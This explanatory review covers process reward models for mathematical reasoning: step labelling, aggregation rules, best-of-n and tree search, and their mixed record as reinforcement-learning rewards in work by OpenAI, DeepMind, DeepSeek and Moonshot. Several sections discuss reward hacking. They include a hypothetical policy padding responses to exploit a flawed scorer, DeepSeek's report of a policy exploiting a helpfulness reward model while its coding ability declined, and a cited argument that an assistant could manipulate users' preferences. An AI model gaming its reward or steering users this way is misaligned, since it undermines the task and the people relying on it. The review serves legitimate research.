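# Process reward models in search and as reinforcement learning rewards

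## What a process reward model is and the two ways it is used

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning that a large language model writes out before giving an answer. The problems mostly come from mathematics, where an answer key can show whether the result is right. Researchers use PRMs in two ways. They have a language model write several responses to one problem and use the scores to choose which response to keep, or which unfinished one to continue. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring steps more likely.

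A PRM that is good at selecting responses can still fail as a reinforcement learning reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on human step labels and used it to pick the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. Its picks were right 60.0% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, similar to eight published PRMs (60.0% to 60.8%). But when they trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same PRM's scores, training collapsed in under 50 iterations, even with a reward formula designed to prevent such collapses. A second PRM, built without any labels, picked about as well (60.1%), and training on its scores continued to the end of the run without collapsing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field,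 concludes that step scores often help in selection and search but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts.

### What the model computes

Write p for the problem and a_1, a_2, …, a_n for the steps of a response. A PRM is a function

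r_t = R(p, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a_t)

that returns a score for step t, given the problem and the steps before it. Nothing written after step t affects the score. In the common design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out, R is itself a language model with a small scoring layer on top, and a sigmoid function squeezes the output into the range between 0 and 1. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before they score it, which costs more time.

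The definition of a step is a convention. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) trained their language model to put each step on its own line, while other groups split the text at blank lines.

The following example uses a problem that Lightman and colleagues gave to their human labelers. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The two three-step responses below differ because the second doesn't double the 7. The scores are invented for illustration.

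| | Response A | Score | Response B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Call the numerator x, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.9 | Call the numerator x, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.9 |
| Step 2 | Cross-multiply: 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.8 | Cross-multiply: 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.2 |
| Step 3 | So x = 14 | 0.9 | So x = 7 | 0.3 |

An outcome reward is based only on the final result, not on the working. A program compares the final answer with the known one (or, for code, runs tests) and returns a single number for the whole response, here 1 for A and 0 for B. Many papers call this a verifiable reward. It can't be computed for a new problem whose answer nobody has yet.

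An outcome reward model (ORM) fills that gap by estimating whether a complete response is correct without using an answer key. To train one, researchers sample many responses to problems with known answers, label each response right or wrong by its final answer, and fit a model to predict the label. A known flaw of these labels is that a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same label as one with sound reasoning.

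### What a step label means

A PRM learns from labelled steps in much the same way. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss between each step's score r_t and its label y_t, −[y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)], summed over the steps. Papers define y_t in one of two ways.

A correctness label records whether a step is free of error. A value label records the chance that the language model would reach the right answer if it continued from that step. The two can disagree, because a correct step may not help the model reach the answer, and the model may notice an incorrect step later and repair it. A value label also depends on which language model continues, since a stronger one recovers from more mistakes, while a correctness label does not. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the name PRM for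 models that judge correctness and call the others value models. Most authors use PRM for both, so the two kinds are called correctness-type and value-type PRMs here.

The first correctness labels came from people. Lightman and colleagues paid labelers to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 responses to 12,000 problems. The labelers mostly saw responses that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because those were sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first wrong step. Gadetsky and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that later steps can be hard to label. In response B, for example, the third step follows from the second, but it is unclear whether it should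 count as correct.

Human labels are expensive, and the usual way round the cost produces value labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, take a response, cut it off after step t, and have a language model finish it N times (they used N = 8). These continuations are called Monte Carlo rollouts. The soft label is the fraction that reach the known answer:

y_t = (number of continuations that end correctly) / N

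The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two of eight continuations from step 2 of response B correct the error and reach 14. The soft label is then 0.25 and the hard label is 1, even though the step is false. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, mainly because they could represent the two labels with two special tokens in an ordinary language-model pipeline.

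A third source of step labels is a judging model. Zhang and colleagues prompted a large general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check each step of 860,000 responses, and they also made rollout labels for the same responses. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and tested both on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires a model to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The PRM trained on rollout labels got an F1 score (a combined accuracy on flawed and flawless responses) of 40.1, and the one trained on the judge's labels got 46.5. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K got 56.5 with fewer than a third as many samples. The human labels are for different responses, so only the comparison between the first two PRMs isolates the effect of the labelling method.

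When the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight responses, their ranking reversed. The PRM trained on rollout labels, which was the worst at finding errors, scored 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. These gaps are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%.

### From step scores to a single score

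An aggregation rule is a formula that combines a response's step scores into one number, so that whole responses can be compared. Four rules are common.

| Aggregation rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The minimum scores a response by its worst step. With a correctness-type PRM, if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that all the steps are right. Lightman and colleagues used the product as their default, though later papers often cite them for the minimum. They found little difference between the two, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the minimum, but noted that the product slightly penalizes long responses. If response A had spread the same working over six steps at 0.9 each, its minimum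 would rise to 0.9 while its product fell to 0.53. Its sum would more than double, to 5.4.

For a value-type PRM, the last score is the natural choice because it already estimates the chance that the whole response is right. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used such a PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* and found that the last score worked best of the rules they tried. Gadetsky and colleagues, using a correctness-type PRM, also slightly preferred the last score to the product. Few people rerank by the sum of the scores, but reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up.

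### Choosing among responses while the policy stays fixed

The policy is the language model that writes the reasoning. In everything under this heading its weights never change.

The simplest method is best-of-n reranking. The policy independently writes n complete responses to the same problem. The PRM scores every step, the aggregation rule reduces each response's step scores to one number, and the response with the highest number is selected. If A and B are the only candidates, A is selected under all four rules. Published values of n range from 8 to well over a thousand.

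A common variant, weighted best-of-n, adds up the scores of all responses that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If the policy wrote one response like A and three like B, a majority vote would return 7. Weighted best-of-n would return 14, because under the minimum rule the one correct response scores 0.8 and the three wrong ones total 0.6.

Reranking spends effort on responses that went wrong early. Guided search uses the step scores while the response is still under way. Here is beam search as Snell and colleagues ran it, with a budget of N partial responses and a branching factor M:

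1. The policy writes N candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores them.
3. The search keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The policy writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. Scoring, pruning and extending repeat until the responses end, or until 40 rounds have passed.

The search then applies weighted best-of-n to the N finished responses. In the algebra problem with N = 4 and M = 2, a branch that contains 5x = 6x − 7 scores 0.2 after the second round. If two other branches score higher, the search drops it before generating its step 3. The drawback is that the PRM must now score unfinished responses, and a scoring error that drops one also removes every response that would have continued from it.

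Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps a tree whose nodes are partial responses, so it can return to a branch that it earlier passed over. In each round, the algorithm walks down from the root, favouring children that have scored well or that it has seldom visited. At the end of the walk, the policy adds new steps, and the algorithm estimates how promising the new node is. Classical MCTS gets this estimate by playing the position out to the end, often many times. With a PRM, the score of the new step replaces those rollouts. The algorithm then passes the estimate back up the tree and updates the averages that guide the next walk.

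Snell and colleagues tested lookahead search, a simpler relative of MCTS. Before beam search decides whether to keep a step, the policy generates up to k further steps with no randomness, and the PRM's score at the end of those steps is used as the score of the original step. With k = 0 this is ordinary beam search. The number of samples rises to N × (k + 1). They argue that the method is a fair substitute for MCTS at this stage because the random exploration in MCTS mostly serves to learn a value function, and a trained, frozen PRM already supplies one.

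### Training the policy on the scores

Reinforcement learning describes the same process in other words. The state s_t is the problem together with the steps so far, (p, a_1, …, a_{t−1}). The action a_t is the next step. The PRM's score r_t is the reward for taking that action in that state. The aim is to change the policy so that it collects more reward, and the training loop runs like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each of a batch of problems.
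2. The PRM scores every step. Since language models train token by token (a token is a word or part of one), the score goes to the last token of the step and the other tokens get zero.
3. The algorithm adds up the rewards from each step onwards. This total is the return.
4. It subtracts a baseline, which represents how well the policy does on average. The difference is the advantage.
5. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers that of tokens with a negative one, and starts again with the updated policy.

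The expected return of a step has its own symbol:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ]

E stands for the average over the ways the policy might continue. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards get less weight, and when γ = 1, all rewards count in full. The formula is a rule for credit assignment, which means dividing credit for a result among the steps that led to it. Each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps.

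Two algorithms recur in this literature, and the relevant difference between them is the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, trained to predict the return from the text so far. PPO also clips each update to limit how much a single batch can change a token's probability, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Wang and colleagues used PPO with a reward at the end of every step, given by a PRM trained on the same kind of rollout labels that they used for reranking.

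Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares responses to the same problem with one another. Given an outcome reward, it takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's mean, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every token of the response. Given a PRM, it normalises each step score against all the step scores in the group and then sums from each step onwards. (A close relative, RLOO, uses the average of the other responses in the group as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues chose it, and so did Gadetsky and colleagues.)

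If A and B form a group and γ = 1, the step scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Step | Score | Return | Advantage with PRM | Advantage with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | +2.01 | +1 |
| A2 (5x = 6x − 14) | 0.8 | 1.7 | +1.23 | +1 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.78 | +1 |
| B1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −2.01 | −1 |
| B2 (5x = 6x − 7) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −2.80 | −1 |
| B3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.23 | −1 |

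Step 1 has the same wording in both responses, so its two updates roughly cancel under either reward, as they should for a step that had nothing to do with the error. In the rest of response B, the outcome reward penalizes the false step and the harmless one after it equally, while the PRM penalizes the false step most. The argument for training on step scores is that they identify where the mistake is, and a policy trained with that information should need fewer examples.

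Reinforcement learning depends on the PRM's scores being right, and it can amplify scoring errors in a way that reranking does not. Suppose that the PRM gave 0.95 to any step that merely restated the problem. In best-of-n reranking, a response made only of restatements could win, but the fixed policy would seldom write one, and a win on one problem would not change its behaviour on the next. In training, the first such response would get a large positive advantage, so the policy would write more of them. The next batch would then contain more to reward, and after enough rounds the policy might write little else. Reward hacking means gaining a high reward in this way, without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. Over-optimization is the broader term for selecting or training so hard on an imperfect score that true accuracy falls while the score keeps rising.

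## Early evidence that step scores help in both reranking and training

Until late 2024, researchers commonly expected that a PRM good enough to rerank responses would also make a good reward for training. Lightman and colleagues wrote in their introduction that, in either use, the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model. They measured reliability by best-of-n accuracy. If that accuracy alone is enough to measure how good a PRM is, anything that improves a PRM for reranking should also improve it for training.

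The expectation has not held up in that simple form. DeepSeek, whose researchers worked on two of the papers below, later dropped PRMs from training. According to *PRPO* (2026), people who still train on step scores commonly add the average step score to an outcome reward.

There were good arguments for the expectation at the time, mainly the credit-assignment argument above that step scores show a policy where its mistake is. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument about training the reward model itself. On hard problems nearly every response contains an error somewhere, so an ORM learns little from one more "wrong answer" label. They believe their PRM did so well because its labels showed where the error was.

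The other argument was about safety. A policy trained only on final answers may learn to reach them through reasoning that nobody would accept, while a policy trained on step scores is rewarded for reasoning that people have endorsed. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the nudge earns no extra reward later. Safer methods often reduce performance, but Lightman and colleagues found that step labels improved it, which strengthened the case for using them.

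### Reranking on easy and hard problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome feedback on a natural language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the dataset's worked solutions, then generated 96 responses with it for each of 1,319 test problems.

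The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake. Human annotators judged trace error on 200 problems per model. For example, one model got the right number of face masks after writing that there are 2 days in a day.

For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 responses, which gave 9,856 step labels. The ORM learned from final answers alone, though it made a prediction after every step. Both models then chose among the 96 responses by a weighted vote.

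| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models were far better than a plain vote, but the PRM was barely better than the ORM. Their trace error rates are too close to tell apart. The PRM's ranges from 0.5% to 6.5% and the ORM's from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see a mistake.

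The near tie probably arose because the ORM had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to solve the problem internally and check the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

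Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for the PRM. They worked on MATH, started from GPT-4, and had about eighty times as many step labels. Their PRM reached 78.2% accuracy when choosing among 1,860 responses to each of 500 test problems. Their ORM did slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of responses.

That comparison was confounded because the two reward models had learned from different responses. The ORM had about ten times as many, while the PRM's were mostly convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with small models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. They trained reward models on identical sets of responses and varied only the labels, which were either the large PRM's labels for each step, its single verdict on the whole response, or a check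 of the final answer. At every training set size, the reward models trained on step labels were best at selecting from 500 responses. A small number of step labels also did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain the near tie on GSM8K.

Two further results suggested that a PRM might be robust. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, which were too new to be in the training data, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the easiest fifth of MATH, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as it chose from more responses, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong response that it rated highly. The PRM showed no sign of this small-scale over-optimization.

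Lightman and colleagues did not test whether such a PRM would also hold up as a reward for training the policy. They kept the policy fixed at each model scale and left improving it with reinforcement learning as a natural next step. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), attributes the result to a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which reads as if OpenAI had trained the policy on the PRM's scores. In the paper, the step labels were used only to train the PRM.

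### The first training runs

Uesato and colleagues did train policies, using a method called expert iteration. Their version with the PRM worked like this:

1. The policy writes 96 candidates for the next step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes part of the response.
3. The first two stages repeat until the response reaches a final answer or 15 steps.
4. The policy learns to imitate the finished responses by ordinary fine-tuning.
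5. The cycle starts again with the improved policy, for five rounds in all.

Unlike PPO and GRPO, this method treats each step as a separate episode, so it never adds step scores into a return. It also trains the policy only on the winning candidates, without penalizing the losing ones.

For comparison, they trained one policy to imitate the complete responses that the ORM scored highest and another to imitate randomly chosen responses with a correct final answer. The table shows each trained policy's final-answer error for a single response and for a majority vote over 96 responses.

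| Training | Single response | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Responses with a correct answer | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Responses chosen by the ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Responses built step by step with the PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% |

Training on the PRM's choices clearly helped. Under majority voting, it did much better than the answer check. On single responses, it did only slightly better, and the ORM did best.

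The stronger evidence for reward models came from the reasoning itself. In another set of runs, the policy started with a few examples in its prompt and was not trained on the worked solutions. When it was trained on correct final answers, its trace error was 12.4%, even after reranking with the ORM. Training it on the ORM's choices instead lowered the trace error to 5.5%. Because that ORM behaved much like a step checker, Uesato and colleagues take the result as support for using step feedback, or something that imitates it, where sound reasoning matters.

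Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test of the common expectation. They trained a PRM on automatic rollout labels and tested it in both reranking and training. The hard labels from four rollouts agreed with hand labels on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. As a reranker, the PRM did well with strong policies. With 256 responses per problem from DeepSeek-67B, its picks were right 93.3% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 92.6% for an ORM and 88.2% for a majority vote. On the 500 MATH problems, the PRM scored 47.0%, the ORM 45.3% and the majority vote 45.4%.

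Math-Shepherd then trained two smaller models with PPO on the step scores. With one response per problem, Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM as the reward reached 81.8% and 31.3%. LLaMA2-7B also did better with the PRM than with the ORM, scoring 73.2% versus 70.8% on GSM8K and 21.6% versus 20.8% on MATH. This is the strongest early evidence that one PRM can be used for both reranking and training, since it beat the ORM in both uses on both benchmarks.

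A few months later, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a different algorithm, GRPO, and reported a similar comparison. DeepSeek's researchers used GRPO to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters twice, once on outcome scores and once on step scores. The version trained on step scores did better on both benchmarks. The researchers published training curves but gave no final figures in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The result was enough for them to list better PRMs among three priorities for future reward models. They also cited an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, and they wanted algorithms that could tolerate such noise.

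*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) reports mixed results from training with a PRM based on PRM800K. An aggregation rule combined the step scores into one reward for each response. Most rules raised accuracy on GSM8K, but all of them lowered it on MATH, where an ORM helped. The best rule on GSM8K was the maximum, which rewards a response for its single best step regardless of its mistakes. That would be surprising if the policy was learning from the PRM to avoid errors. When Lightman and colleagues reranked responses, the choice between the minimum and the product hardly mattered, so the rule's large effect here was an early sign that training and reranking have different requirements.

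By the end of 2024, teams no longer always trained on a PRM that reranked well. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a PRM beat an ORM at picking the best of 64 responses on MATH, for reward models of every size tested. The researchers still trained their policies only on the ORM. Their PRM had step labels only for mathematics, and its results on science questions and code were mixed.

### How the gains compare

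Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, and Wang and colleagues, report enough figures to compare reranking with training. The first column below shows accuracy calculated from DeepMind's error rates. The other two show results for Mistral-7B with reward models of the same size.

| Accuracy | GSM8K, 70B model | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | MATH, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, before training | 58.9% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
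| Majority vote | 77.7% | 83.9% | 35.1% |
| Reranking with ORM | 85.2% | 86.2% | 36.4% |
| Reranking with PRM | 85.9% | 87.1% | 37.3% |
| One response, after training on ORM | 68.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| One response, after training on PRM | 65.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The reranking and training scores in the MATH column are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues reranked on 500 problems but tested the trained policy on the whole test set. They found, however, that the two sets gave similar results.

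Reranking with the PRM adds 27.0, 9.2 and 8.7 percentage points across the three columns over a single response from the model before RL training, while training on the PRM adds 6.7, 6.2 and 4.4. Most of the reranking gain comes from generating many responses, and a majority vote achieves that part without any reward model. The PRM adds 8.2, 3.2 and 2.2 points beyond the vote. Step scores also explain only part of the training gain, since training on the ORM helps too.

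The gap between PRM and ORM is a better measure of what step labels add. In reranking, it is under one point in all three columns. In training with Mistral-7B, the PRM leads by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, so Wang and colleagues had some reason to think that step scores would help most in training. In the DeepMind runs, however, the PRM was 3.2 points behind the ORM. The two groups used different algorithms and very different amounts of step data, so these figures don't show which result was typical.

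Reranking also takes more computation at inference, since it needs 96 or 256 responses per question, while a trained policy keeps its improvement with only one. The gains partly overlap when the two are combined. On GSM8K, PPO improved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 6.2 points with single responses but only 1.3 points with reranking. On MATH, more of the gain remained after reranking, with accuracy rising from 37.3% to 41.1%. DeepSeekMath suggests why the gains may overlap. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K responses, but not the share of problems for which at least one of K responses was right. Training had made the policy more likely to give correct answers it could already reach, and reranking also works by selecting such answers.

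### What the training runs left untested

All of these policies wrote short responses. Uesato and colleagues capped responses at 15 steps, Wang and colleagues at 512 tokens, and the main DeepSeekMath run at 1,024 tokens. Under such limits, a policy can't collect much reward by adding needless steps, even when the algorithm sums the step scores. These runs therefore provide little evidence of how much a policy might pad its responses without a tight limit.

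The experiments also involved limited optimization against the reward model. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and reported the one with the lowest error on the test problems, so a decline in later rounds would not appear in their results. Wang and colleagues and the main DeepSeekMath run both used a penalty for drifting from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.04. None of these papers describes optimizing a policy against a fixed PRM until true accuracy fell, which would show how much optimization the PRM can withstand.

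Wang and colleagues mention no answer check in their PPO reward, and the version of GRPO with step scores had none either, so both trained on a PRM alone, apart from the drift penalty. Neither experiment showed that this works without short responses and a restraint on drift, or that it beats a reward based on checked answers. The outcome reward in both comparisons came from a learned model, which a policy can also exploit. DeepSeekMath did include a method that used checked answers, and GRPO outperformed it, but that method only reinforced correct responses and never penalized wrong ones, so the difference could come from the algorithm as easily as from the reward.

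In MATH-SHEPHERD, the PRM lost its advantage over majority voting after PPO training. Before PPO, the PRM's choices on the 500 MATH problems were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After PPO, the PRM's choices were right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger policy. Their explanation fits the results better than the possibility that the policy had learned to exploit the PRM, because the ORM also fell behind the vote even though it was not used in that training run.

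DeepSeek's researchers had the same concern, so they retrained the reward model as the policy changed. They collected new responses from the current policy, mixed in 10% of the older data, and continued training both models. Two rounds improved accuracy on both benchmarks, and most of the gain came in the first.

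## The view of reasoning-model developers: train on checked answers

DeepSeek reported those gains from step scores in early 2024. Within about a year, its researchers had stopped using learned rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rule-based outcome rewards wherever rules can settle a question. The researchers preferred rules because they are hard for a policy to exploit. They also tried PRMs while developing their next model, DeepSeek-R1, but gave them up.

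Moonshot AI left PRMs out of its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 by design and did not describe a failed attempt to use them. Some groups still reward the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did so again when training DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model that writes proofs, which have no final answer to check.

### The reward that DeepSeek used instead

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models. The researchers trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had never seen worked examples chosen by people. They used GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between set tags. They left the content of the reasoning out of the reward because they suspected that human ideas about how to reason would limit what the policy could discover.

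Training with this method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote raised it to 86.7%.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs in training

DeepSeek describes its PRM experiments most fully in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". The researchers call PRMs a reasonable idea with three main limitations.

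The first problem is that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Splitting the text at line breaks suits a short algebra solution, but is harder to justify for responses that run to thousands of tokens and keep returning to earlier points.

The second is that judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label steps at the necessary scale. Elsewhere in the supplement, the researchers make a related point about PPO's baseline network, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. In long reasoning, the policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the early part is a poor guide to how the response will end. A value-type PRM has much the same task, though the researchers don't extend their point to PRMs.

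The third limitation they list is that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining the PRM as the policy changes, as they did in DeepSeekMath, takes extra computation and complicates the training pipeline.

The developers accept that PRMs are good at reranking responses and guiding a search. Their main objection to using PRMs in training is that the benefits were limited compared with the added computation in their large-scale reinforcement learning experiments. They also caution that their failures don't show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models.

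Of the reasons in this account, only reward hacking can explain why a PRM would succeed at reranking but fail as a training reward. Vague steps and unreliable labels should make a PRM worse at reranking too. They could explain the gap only if training were more sensitive to the resulting errors, which is the hacking argument again. That argument isn't specific to step scores, and *DeepSeek-R1* rules out learned outcome models for reasoning tasks on the same grounds. The paper's objection is therefore to training at scale on any learned reward, whether it scores steps or whole responses.

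The evidence for this is thin for PRMs. The supplement covers the PRM runs in one paragraph, with no training curves or benchmark scores. It doesn't describe how the researchers labelled the steps or turned step scores into returns. They support "inevitably" only by citing earlier research on over-optimization. The missing formula for returns matters because Cheng and colleagues reply that adding up step scores causes the hacking, and that a different formula prevents it.

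### The reward hacking that DeepSeek documented

DeepSeek did publish a curve for another learned reward. DeepSeek-R1 also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, where no answer key exists. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers trained a reward model for this on 66,000 pairs of responses. Their earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones.

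These precautions weren't enough. A plot in the supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising over a training run of several hundred steps while the policy gets worse at problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The researchers call this reward hacking and suggest that the policy learned to exploit systematic errors in the reward model.

When training the final model, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. They found that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking.

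This is good evidence that training on a learned reward can damage reasoning within a few hundred updates, but it is weaker evidence about PRMs. The helpfulness model gave one score to a whole response, based on the final summary and not the reasoning before it. It had also learned only from questions that didn't call for reasoning. A PRM trained on mathematical steps is at least meant to measure the skill the policy is supposed to gain. The plot also doesn't show what the policy did to raise its reward, so some of the decline in programming could have come from the policy's shift towards conversation.

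### Why the earlier runs may have escaped the problem

DeepSeek doesn't give the settings of its failed PRM runs. If they resembled those of R1-Zero, the policy had far more freedom than in the DeepSeekMath run in which step scores worked better.

| | DeepSeekMath, main run | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Coefficient of the drift penalty | 0.04 | 0.001 |

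The drift penalty in R1-Zero was also weaker than its coefficient suggests, because the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. This let the policy keep moving away from its starting point. Training lasted 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. If a PRM had supplied the reward, it would have had to score every reasoning step in those responses, and each response would have given the policy a chance to find a flaw in the PRM.

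The early PPO runs may have had a further safeguard. According to the supplement, PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token. These penalties add up over a response, which may discourage long ones. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the training objective, outside the reward. Wang and colleagues used PPO, so adding steps may have increased their policy's reward less than it would have under GRPO.

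None of this proves that scale caused the failure. A direct test would use the same PRM and vary the length limit and the drift penalty, but neither DeepSeek paper reports one.

### Tree search as a training method

DeepSeek's other unsuccessful attempt was with Monte Carlo tree search. The model for it was AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, in which search produces better moves and the program then learns from them. The supplement describes a similar loop for language models:

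1. The policy marks its reasoning steps with tags, which divide the response into parts that the search can work with.
2. MCTS looks for answers to a set of questions, guided by a value model that the researchers have already trained.
3. The policy and the value model both train on the resulting questions and answers.
4. The loop starts again with the two updated models.

The researchers ran into two problems. First, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially in text, while the search space in chess is relatively well defined. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the policy stuck with a solution that was only the best in its neighbourhood. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its quality directly affects the quality of the answers. A value model that is accurate for single steps is hard to train, and without one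 the policy had trouble improving from round to round.

They conclude that MCTS can improve answers at inference with a pre-trained value model, but that using it to steadily improve the policy remains a significant challenge. This is the same split between inference and training as with PRMs, and again they give no figures. But here they say the value model was too hard to improve, and don't claim that the policy exploited it. Hacking may therefore not be the only reason a scorer that helps at inference fails in training.

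The loop also resembles Uesato and colleagues' expert iteration, which did improve their policy. But their search was much smaller than the one DeepSeek attempted, because they worked on grade-school problems with short responses.

### Kimi k1.5 and the value of mistakes

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI trained a reasoning model without complex techniques such as MCTS, value functions and PRMs. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.4% and 94.8% for OpenAI's o1. These results show that a developer could match the best reasoning models of the time without step rewards, but not whether step rewards would have helped, since there was no comparison run with a PRM.

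The researchers argue that a separate search algorithm should be unnecessary because a search can be written out as one long text. A search algorithm tries a step, gets a judgement of it and decides where to go next. A policy with room for enough text (up to 128,000 tokens in their training) can learn to try steps, notice errors and go back within a single response. The policy then does the judging that a separate PRM would otherwise do.

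Moonshot's researchers also explain why they trained without a value function like PPO's baseline network. Suppose a model solving the algebra problem writes the false step 5x = 6x − 7 and arrives at x = 7. It then checks the result, finds that the fraction would be 7/14 instead of 2/5, goes back and ends with the correct 14. An outcome reward gives credit to every step, including the false one. Even a perfect value function would penalize the false step, because that step lowered the chance of success. The researchers think such steps are well worth exploring, because by making a mistake and recovering from it, the policy learns a pattern of trial and error that it will need on harder problems.

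They offer this as a hypothesis about value functions. It extends fairly naturally to PRMs, since both types would give the false step a lower score, though a value-type PRM would lower it less if the policy usually recovered.

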